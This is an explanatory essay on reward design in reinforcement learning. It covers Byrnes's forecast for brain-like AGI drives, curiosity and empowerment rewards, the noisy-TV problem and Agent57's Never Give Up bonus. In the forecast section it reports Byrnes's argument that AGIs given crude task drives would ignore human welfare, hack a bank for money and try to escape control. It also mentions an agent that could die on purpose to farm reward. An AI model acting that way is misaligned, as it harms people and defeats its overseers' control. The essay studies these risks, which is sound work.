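# Reward Designs in Leading Model-Based and Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Agents, and What They Suggest About Brain-Like AGI

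## What is a reward function, and what would one look like in a brain-like AGI?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number at each step. Developers write or choose the rule before training starts, and it strongly influences what the agent ends up trying to do. Reinforcement learning agents made the news in the 2010s by playing Atari games and Go at a superhuman level. Some researchers expect a descendant of these agents to become brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general intelligence built on the learning algorithms of the human brain.

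Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, expects the developers of a brain-like AGI to give it a reward function that includes curiosity and a score for whatever task they want done, but leaves out the social drives behind human kindness. He makes this prediction in *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), the third post of a series on the safety of brain-like AGI. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the nearest available evidence is what developers have rewarded in the strongest agents they have built so far.

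### The learning loop

An agent stands in a corridor, with a coin worth 1 point two steps to its left and a chest worth 3 points ten steps to its right. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image of its current spot), takes an action (left or right) and gets a reward, which is zero everywhere except at the coin and the chest. The episode ends when it reaches either one. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, and it learns by changing the policy so that it earns more reward.

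More of what, exactly? The agent maximises its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the coin contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the chest 0.9⁹ × 3 ≈ 1.16, so the agent does better by walking right. With γ = 0.8, the figures are 0.8 and about 0.40, so it does better by walking left, even though the rewards are the same. One can also interpret the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second then has an expected lifetime of about two seconds.

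The value of a position is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Standing next to the chest gives no reward, but that position has a value of 3 for an agent that is about to step right. In many algorithms, the agent learns values by updating an estimate after each step. It moves the estimate for the position it just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the position it reached. When the agent first reaches the chest, only the neighbouring position gains value. On each later visit the gain spreads one position further back, until the starting position also gains value and the agent heads right from the outset.

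An agent that learns only in this way is model-free. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after a given action, and often what reward it will get. Once the model covers the corridor, the agent can use it to predict that ten steps to the right lead to 3 points, without walking there again.

A world model does not supply preferences. If MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, always received zero reward, Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), it would emit random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice". His *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) uses the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which gets steadily better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but steadily better at losing if a programmer swaps the signs and leaves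 the rest of the code unchanged. The reward function is a very small part of the source code but has an outsized effect on the result.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

If we put the chest two hundred steps away and remove the coin, an agent that starts by moving at random will almost never reach the chest. It then gets only zero rewards and has nothing to learn from. This problem is called sparse reward, and one common remedy is to reward the agent for something besides the task.

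*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic reward as an incentive from an external source that is directly related to the task. Intrinsic reward is usually not tied to a particular task and encourages behaviour, such as exploration, that helps with solving problems in general. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more precise criterion, which is that an intrinsic reward must depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and not on hidden properties of the environment. A bonus of 0.1 for each spot the agent has not visited before meets this criterion, because the agent can keep the list of visited spots itself. A bonus for each step closer to the chest does not, because calculating it requires the chest's location, which is hidden from the agent.

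Developers usually add the two kinds together:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The coefficient β sets how much the intrinsic part of the reward counts. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically fix β and tune it by hand, even though its value can strongly affect learning. In the corridor, an agent with too small a β gets stuck near the start, while an agent with too large a β may keep visiting new spots instead of opening the chest, which would end the episode.

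The best-known intrinsic rewards are curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for novelty, prediction error or information gained. Yu and colleagues also describe empowerment, a reward for being in states from which the agent has the most control over what happens next. "Intrinsic" refers to where the reward number comes from. In both cases a developer decided to reward the behaviour, so the agent did not come by the motive on its own.

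### Reward, auxiliary loss and choice of task

Reward is only one of the ways developers shape an agent's behaviour, and the others are easily mistaken for it. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a measure of error called a loss. Besides training the corridor agent on reward, its developers might add an auxiliary loss by training the same network to predict the next camera image. Murphy notes that such prediction can be a useful training signal, and it may well make the agent a better navigator. But a bad prediction doesn't lower the agent's return, so the agent has no reason to choose places it predicts well over places it predicts badly.

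Byrnes makes the same distinction in reply to a reader who asked whether curiosity might just be the cortex trying to reduce its prediction error. He answers that self-supervised learning changes weights, whereas a motivation to reduce prediction error would involve decisions and rewards. The effect of prediction error therefore depends on how it is used. As a loss, it makes the agent better at predicting wherever it happens to go. As a positive reward, it leads the agent to look for surprises. As a negative reward, it would favour sitting in a dark room where nothing changes, and Byrnes remarks that people do not spend much time doing that.

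Developers add an entropy bonus to the learning objective to favour varied actions, which helps the agent explore. The bonus is not a curiosity reward, because varied actions earn it equally in a new corridor and in one the agent has crossed a thousand times.

Developers can also keep the reward the same and change what the agent trains on. They might start the agent beside the chest and move the starting point back as it improves, or add a second agent to the corridor and a door that opens only when both push. The two agents may then learn to cooperate, but the reward still depends only on treasure, and either agent would stop cooperating if treasure became easier to get alone. Similarly, an agent that simply imitates recordings of people will do many humanlike things that no reward function rewarded.

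Human data is harder to classify because it can also become a reward. Yu and colleagues review methods that fit a reward model to demonstrations, stated goals or people's preferences between two pieces of behaviour. The agent then maximises the model's output. Recordings that the agent copies are training data, but when a model fitted to those recordings scores the agent's behaviour, its output is a reward. We can classify any ingredient by asking whether learning pushes the agent to choose actions that get more of it.

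### The brain's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, one learned component proposes actions or plans and another estimates their value. In his account, the brain already works this way and divides into two parts.

The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution hardwired it with species-specific rules, and one of its functions is to send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes calls the components of this reward function innate drives. Differences in these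 drives explain how similar learning machinery can lead a squirrel to bury nuts and a human to pursue status.

Explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, emerge when innate drives act on learned concepts, and they can conflict with those drives. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to the 2025 post, Byrnes cites people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their reward function would assign the drug a high reward, but their learned value function assigns a low value to the plan of taking it. So although developers write the reward function directly, knowing it is not enough to determine what the agent will want.

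Social drives pose a special difficulty in this scheme, because it is unclear how a hardwired circuit could reward kindness to a friend. The Steering Subsystem has its own senses, such as a brainstem circuit in mice that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and triggers flight. But it has no access to learned concepts like "friend" or "colleague", because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent them. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a neuroscientist's essay in Asterisk, explains Byrnes's proposal, in which circuits he calls Thought Assessors tie learned concepts to innate reactions by learning to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do.

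The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but cites supporting evidence. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many special-purpose rules there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation aversive and drive the animals to seek company. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. His forecast about developers requires only a powerful learner with what he calls a reward function slot in its source code, where programmers can put whatever they want, rather than the full anatomy.

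### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of that slot into three categories. Category A is whatever the Steering Subsystem must do for general intelligence to develop at all. His main candidate is a curiosity drive, which he argues is needed for bootstrapping. A knowledgeable AGI trying to invent a better solar cell would seek out new information without such a drive, because it would have learned that doing so works. An AGI that knows nothing has not learned this, so it needs the drive early in training but could probably do without it later.

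Curiosity alone might also fail to produce a useful AGI. Byrnes imagines one that spends eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology. He therefore adds a possible drive to attend to human activity and language, citing evidence that the brainstem of newborns directs their attention to faces and speech. This drive would reward looking at and listening to people, regardless of how they fare. The last candidate is a vaguer set of signals that help establish the learning system's architecture. Byrnes puts a question mark after every item in Category A.

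Category B is everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, the fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind altruism, love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of justice. Byrnes thinks intelligence does not require the social instincts, mainly because high-functioning sociopaths exist. Those he has known could master science and carry out elaborate plans, and an AI that could do everything they do would count as AGI. The argument rests partly on personal acquaintance, and Byrnes grants that sociopaths do have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. It is therefore better evidence that intelligence does not require kindness than that it does not require any social drive.

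Category C covers every drive that is not found in humans, most of them unlike anything in any animal. Byrnes imagines a machine learning researcher forced to build an AI that increases a bank balance. He is confident that the researcher's reward function would involve the bank balance, and he thinks it would work until the AI became competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Other examples are a drive to invent a better solar cell and a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, which he says nobody knows how to implement. A game score also belongs here, because no brain contains a circuit that gives reward for points in an Atari game.

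### The prediction and what would test it

Byrnes expects that, by default, researchers will reverse-engineer the Learning Subsystem and combine it with Category A drives, because that is the most direct path to AGI. They will add obvious Category C drives as they go. He thinks they will leave Category B drives, such as altruism, until they have a working AGI, and will then have to work out in a hurry how to build them.

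Byrnes's reasons are mostly about incentives. Building powerful systems leads to publications, jobs, promotions and grants, and it impresses colleagues. Nobody currently knows how the brain implements its social drives, and building an AGI doesn't require finding out, so people in a hurry have little reason to try. Category C drives are easy to write and perform well as long as the systems are weak. Byrnes also thinks habit plays a part. In the 2025 post, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that the rest is about how to maximise it.

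The qualification "by default" matters because Byrnes allows that developers could install Category B drives if researchers first work out how those drives operate and then persuade developers to use them. He also argues that AGIs built on the default path, with obvious Category C drives such as raising a bank balance, would be indifferent to human welfare and would try to escape control once they could. This claim about consequences could be wrong even if he is right about what developers will do. He thinks Category C may well also contain drives that would be very good for safety, but somebody has to find them first.

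The forecast gains support if the developers of existing agents combined a task score with a curiosity reward and left out any social reward, particularly where there were other agents or people for a social reward to apply to. A missing social reward in a single-player game is weak evidence, because the game has nobody to be kind to. This limits what we can learn from Agent57, DeepMind's Atari player, and from many of the tasks given to Dreamer, a family of agents that practise inside a learned world model.

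Byrnes's forecast about curiosity would be weaker if the strongest agents explored well without any curiosity reward, relying on an entropy bonus, well-chosen tasks or human recordings. His forecast about social drives would be weaker if developers had put social rewards into leading agents, especially if they had done so to improve performance. He expects developers to neglect social drives because he thinks they can reach AGI without them, and he leaves open whether these drives help with intelligence at all. If a social reward raised scores, the same incentives would encourage developers to include it, contrary to his forecast.

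Not every social reward would resemble a human one, though. Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in the literature depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He thinks human social drives also respond to what the person is thinking, so someone can feel sympathy for a friend who is far away. Rewarding an agent for a teammate's points would show that developers are willing to reward something social, but not that they can reproduce compassion.

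People disagree about how relevant chatbots are to AGI. When a reader asked whether the helpfulness of today's language models was evidence that developers know how to make AGI helpful, Byrnes replied that it was irrelevant because the two kinds of system differ too much. If he is right, the evidence has to come mainly from agents that learn most of what they can do from reward.

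## How is curiosity turned into a reward?

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became a standard test of exploration because its rewards are hard to find. The player guides an explorer through the 24 rooms of the first level, and the first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach the key, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Falling from a platform or touching the skull kills the explorer. Many of the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart, even for a perfect player.

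An agent that learns only from points has to find the first ones by luck. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) show that the expected search time grows exponentially with the number of steps that have to go right. In their example, an agent on a cliff path has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that makes it fall and start again. If the only reward is N steps away, the agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to find it, or about a million for N = 20. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

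Early agents did badly at the game. DeepMind's DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a later algorithm, A3C, also scored 0 and that its trained agent usually died almost at once. But agents can learn something from points alone. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, averaged 2,497 points without intrinsic reward. The average human scores 4,753.

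Researchers have invented many intrinsic rewards to close such gaps. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) groups them by what they are computed from: the agent's predictions (curiosity), the spread of states it visits (entropy), or the relation between its choices and their outcomes (competency, which includes empowerment). Some rewards combine several of these.

### Visit counts

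The simplest way to reward novelty is to count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the reward is:

r = β / √N(s)

With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root is used because statistical uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits.

Counting breaks down when the states are images, since an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compare the probability ρ before the model trains on the current screen with the probability ρ′ afterwards. If the model were a simple tally of n screens, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), and solving for N gives:

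N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one viewing raises a screen's estimated probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, a version of DQN learned to move through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

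### Prediction error

Another approach is to reward the agent when its world model is wrong. The idea goes back at least to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber on "curiosity and boredom" in neural controllers. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the size of the error. As the model improves in one place, the reward there fades and the agent moves on.

Predicting every pixel of an image is a poor basis for this reward. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent could never predict where each leaf would be, so it would keep earning reward for watching something that has no effect on it. They wanted the reward to depend only on things the agent can control or that can affect it.

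Their solution, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), has two learned models. The inverse model looks at two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns to summarise each observation as a list of features, written φ(s). It has no reason to include the leaves in these features, because the leaves carry no information about the action. The forward model then predicts the features of the next observation from the current features and the action. Its error is the reward:

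r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is what the agent found, and η sets the scale. An agent trained with this reward and none from the game got through a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses a prediction problem that has nothing to do with the future. Two neural networks receive the same screen. The first, the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent encounters and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the predictor's error:

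r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Suppose each network outputs two numbers. In a room the agent has crossed a thousand times, the target outputs (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.3), so the bonus is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. In a room the agent has entered for the first time, the target outputs (−0.5, 0.9) and the predictor, which has not trained on anything similar, outputs (0.3, 0.3). This bonus is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a hundred times larger. The bonus shrinks as the agent returns and the predictor trains on the new room. Burda and colleagues rescale the bonus because the typical size of the error varies between games and during training.

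The agent's point return ends at "game over", but its curiosity return continues into the next game. If the curiosity return ended too, a failed jump towards a secret room would cut off all future curiosity reward, so the agent might never try it. If the point return continued, the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, well above both PPO and the average human. It was the first method to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But its advantage over PPO varied a lot between games. RND scored 8,666 on Private Eye against PPO's 105, but the two were about level on Solaris, and in Pitfall! neither found any positive reward.

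Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments kept earning a bonus because they were rare in the agent's experience. The bonus helped less with long-term plans. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the final doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and the agent rarely found this strategy.

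Agents can also make progress in this game without curiosity rewards. Salimans and Chen started their agent near the end of a recorded human game and moved the starting point back as it improved, keeping it close to a reward. With the game's points as its only reward, the agent scored 74,500, or about 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions, as in the RND tests. The method needed a human recording and the ability to restart the game at any point in it. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore, which returns to places it has already reached and explores from there, later beat the human record of 1.2 million. Researchers still use the game to test exploration methods, for example in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026).

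### Agents trained on curiosity alone

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested what agents do when their only reward is prediction error. The agents received no reward for scoring points, and the researchers used the game score only to measure the result. The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two versions of a 3D maze.

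They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if it earns +1 for every step it stays alive. Even without the signal, the agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

Scores rose in most of the Atari games. Agents that predicted ICM-style features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of them, and agents that predicted the features of a fixed random network did so in 70%. Random play is easy to beat, but some of the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on points. In Breakout, each brick the agent knocked out made the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earned points by seeking what it couldn't predict. In a larger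 training run, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

In other games, curiosity did not reliably lead to higher scores. Curious agents did worse than random play in some games, and the researchers point to Atlantis and Ice Hockey as problem cases. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing, and its score levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

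Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward often aligns with the game's score because people designed the games. A good designer leads players from one new thing to the next and gives them points along the way. If so, the results are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody designed to be interesting. They still support the more modest claim that curiosity helps an agent find a distant reward. In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end, an agent trained without curiosity never found the reward, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

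### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can earn reward forever by watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict the next image. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal if training ran long enough.

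The ICM features don't help here. They can leave out static that the agent doesn't affect, but now the agent can change the channel with a remote control. The inverse model needs the images on the screen to infer that action, so the features include the random images.

A game can contain such a trap even without a television. The RND experiments made Montezuma's Revenge slightly random by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not reliably predict which side of the boundary it would land on.

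Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a formula that explains the problem:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

Information gain is how much an agent expects to learn from an observation about how its environment works. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair. Each toss carries one bit of surprise, but the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent knows instead that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the first toss also carries one bit of surprise, but it reveals which kind of coin it is, so later tosses carry none. A good curiosity reward would treat these coins differently. As Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) put it in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, an agent that maximises information gain seeks "exactly the surprise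 the model can explain away". Calculating information gain exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers use approximations.

RND avoids part of the problem by training its predictor to match the output of a target network. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can in principle learn that output without having to predict anything random. But a television that never shows the same image twice keeps supplying new screens, and the bonus fades only once the predictor has trained on enough static to handle images it has not encountered.

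Ensemble disagreement approximates information gain more directly. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five world models from different starting weights on different samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fᵢ is one model's prediction and f̄ is the average of all five. In unfamiliar places the models disagree, so a new observation would help show which is right. After enough tosses of a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, the models all learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero even though the squared prediction error stays at 0.25. In a maze with a television, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The disagreement reward doesn't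 depend on the actual outcome, so an agent can calculate it for an action it has only imagined.

Learning progress rewards the agent for getting better at predicting:

r = error before learning − error after learning

If the agent's error in a new corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it earns 0.3. If its error in front of the television stays at 0.9, it earns nothing. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding this drop in error in another 1991 paper. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the idea in the 2000s, in work on how machines might develop mentally on their own, and published a typology of intrinsic motivations in 2009. A 2021 study found that people also track their learning progress as they explore, so learning progress is a plausible part of a human curiosity drive.

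But the agent has to keep checking how much each experience improves its model, which takes a lot of computation. Hou, An and Du reduce this computation in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) by training a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would have made. They compared their method with several others in a version of MountainCar, a simple driving task, with an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers, like a remote control that switches a television to static. The table shows the share of possible states that each agent visited.

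| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress suffered least from the noise, but disagreement led to more exploration without it. In the noisy version, the gap between the two is small compared with the variation across each method's five runs, and the comparison comes from the inventors of one of the methods. The most secure result is that prediction error fell from nearly the best reward without noise to the worst with it.

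Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a way to calculate learning progress with less computation, using a model that adapts to new observations without changing its weights. They proved that, in general, no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions can measure information gain without bias.

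### State entropy and empowerment

An agent can also earn reward for spreading its visits widely, whether or not it can predict what it will find. The entropy of the states it visits is high when it visits many different states about equally often. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) estimates this entropy from distances. A fixed random network turns each observation into a short list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The reward depends on the distance d from the current position to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored ones:

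r = log(d + 1)

A rarely visited state tends to be far from its neighbours. The reward rises from zero at a distance of 0 to about 1.39 at a distance of 3. Unlike an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions, this reward favours varied states. State entropy does not solve the noisy-TV problem either, since random images can be far apart on the map. Hou and colleagues found that a related reward, based on how different a state is from earlier ones in the same episode, kept favouring random transitions.

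Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards control. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the action A tells us about the next state S′. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* splits it into two parts:

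I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first part is the variety of outcomes, and the second is how unpredictable the outcome remains once we know the action. An agent in the middle of an open grid can move to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of its four moves leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and about 1.58 bits. If every action sent it to a random square, the outcomes would vary but the agent couldn't control them, so its empowerment would be zero. For the same reason, the agent gets no reward for random static by itself.

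*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that, with longer sequences of actions, the agent moves towards states from which it can reach the most future states. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes empowerment as "notoriously expensive to compute". This is the main practical obstacle to using empowerment, so developers have to approximate it.

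Empowerment also lasts longer than curiosity as a reward. A reward for information gained fades once the agent understands its environment, but an agent that knows the grid perfectly still has 2 bits of control in the middle of it. Empowerment would therefore give the agent a lasting reason to keep its options open. When several agents share an environment, one agent's empowerment can depend on what the others do. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes coupled empowerment, a version that researchers have proposed as a drive for either supportive or antagonistic behaviour towards others.

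## What is Agent57 rewarded for?

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari test set. Its reward combines the game's points with a novelty bonus called Never Give Up. A separate component, which learns from points alone, adjusts how much the bonus counts.

### Why 57 games defeated earlier agents

The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play a simulated Atari 2600 console. Outside companies designed them to entertain people, so they vary widely and nobody built them to suit a particular algorithm. Researchers train an agent from scratch on each game, ideally with the same settings throughout, and convert its score to a human-normalised score:

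HNS = (agent − random) / (human − random) × 100%

Random play scores 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. That benchmark is fairly low, since the human had played for about two hours, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

By 2019 the best agents averaged many times the human score, but none passed 100% on every game. MuZero passed 100% on 51 games, and R2D2, a model-free DeepMind agent that learns from 256 copies of a game running in parallel, did so on 52. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points out that these agents often learned almost nothing on the remaining games. MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but only 0.4 points on Venture, where the human scored 1,188. Its average over all the games was still higher than Agent57's. The researchers also capped each game at 100% before averaging, so that a few huge scores couldn't hide such failures. On this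 measure MuZero scored 90% and Agent57 100%.

Some of the failures came from poor exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first positive reward. Random play in Pitfall! loses 229 points on average. MuZero and R2D2 both scored exactly 0 in that game, so they had learned to avoid losing points but had not found a way to earn any.

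In Skiing and Solaris, the main difficulty is delayed reward. The player in Skiing races downhill through a series of gates and gets a single reward at the end, which is lower the longer the run took. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The agent has to learn that missing a gate near the top lowered the reward at the end, a problem researchers call long-term credit assignment. MuZero scored −29,968 in Skiing, well below the −17,098 of random play.

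### The Never Give Up reward

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses the exploration problem. Most novelty bonuses fade permanently as the agent gets used to a place, so the agent has no reason to return, even if the place has a door it never tried. The bonus in *Never Give Up* resets every episode, so the agent keeps earning reward for exploring the whole game. The bonus takes four steps to calculate.

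Agent57 first summarises the screen as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The network that does this learns by predicting the agent's actions, as in the intrinsic curiosity module, so it tends to keep information about what the agent controls and drop the rest.

Next, the agent compares the embedding with a memory of the current episode. The memory starts empty and gains one embedding per step. The agent finds the ten nearest stored embeddings and works out how similar each one is to the current one:

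K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to near neighbours, and ε is 0.001. An identical embedding has a similarity of 1, and one at a typical distance has a similarity of about 0.001. The sum of the ten similarities works like a count of earlier visits, so the episodic bonus resembles the visit-count reward:

r_episodic = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

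The constant c, also 0.001, stops the bonus from becoming infinite. If the sum is very large, the bonus drops to zero.

The third step brings in novelty over the agent's whole lifetime, which it measures with the error from random network distillation (RND). The multiplier α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its running average. The agent clips α to between 1 and a maximum of L = 5:

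r_intrinsic = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), L)

The agent can thus earn up to five times the episodic bonus for a screen it has never seen in its lifetime, and at least the episodic bonus for a familiar one. Agent57 then multiplies this intrinsic reward by its weight β and adds the game's points.

Suppose an agent with β = 0.3 enters a room for the first time in any episode. All ten neighbours are at a typical distance, so the similarities add up to about 0.01 and the episodic bonus is 1 / (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 9.9. The RND error is two standard deviations above average, so α is 3. The intrinsic reward is about 29.7, which adds 0.3 × 29.7 ≈ 8.9 to any points the agent scores.

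After thousands of episodes, the room is familiar and α has fallen to its minimum of 1. If the agent stays until four of the ten neighbours match the current screen exactly, the similarities add up to about 4, so the episodic bonus is 0.5 and adds only 0.15 to the reward. But the episodic memory starts empty again in the next episode. Suppose that when the agent reaches the room again, it has stored at least ten embeddings, all from other rooms and at a typical distance. The episodic bonus is then back to about 9.9 and adds about 3.0 to the reward.

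Badia and colleagues tested the embedding in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The only reward was for novelty. With the trained embedding, the agent explored each corridor to its end and then backtracked to find another. With an untrained embedding, it moved back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours made every screen look new. The trained embedding could filter out the colours because the agent had no effect on them. The agent could still be distracted by novelty it controlled, such as a television whose channels it could change.

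### Separating curiosity from the score

The drawback of a bonus that never fades is that an agent trained on the total reward will always spend some of its time looking for novelty. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in a single network, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 maximises points alone, and the researchers used it for the scores they reported. This let them use curiosity to help train the shared network and switch it off for the test.

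This agent averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, the first positive score without human demonstrations, hand-crafted features or tampering with the game's state. It explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before reaching its first reward. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 10,400, but only 3,000 without the RND multiplier. On Pitfall!, removing the multiplier made little difference, and even helped when the agent had only one policy. The researchers suggest that this is because many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, the on-screen timer creates false novelty, and RND draws agents towards danger.

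Another version, trained with no reward for points, scored 383 on Breakout, against 31 for the human, because learning to survive also leads to a high score in that game. On Pong it lost by an average of 8.4 points, while the human won by 14.6. On Montezuma's Revenge it reached 3,400, about a third of the full agent's score. Rewarding novelty therefore helped the agent find points, but it was a poor substitute for rewarding points.

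Never Give Up beat the human on 51 games, no more than MuZero, and failed on some that R2D2 found easy. In Surround, where two snakes try to trap each other, R2D2 won by the maximum of 10 points and Never Give Up lost by 9.3. Trapping the opponent earns a point but ends the round, whereas wandering leads to new positions. In Ice Hockey, the exploratory policies moved around the rink to reach new arrangements of players and did not try to score. Never Give Up's single network had trouble learning such different policies at once.

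The weight on curiosity also needed careful tuning. The average score on Pitfall! fell from 8,400 to 3,300 when the researchers lowered the maximum β from 0.3 to 0.2, and to 1,300 when they raised it to 0.5.

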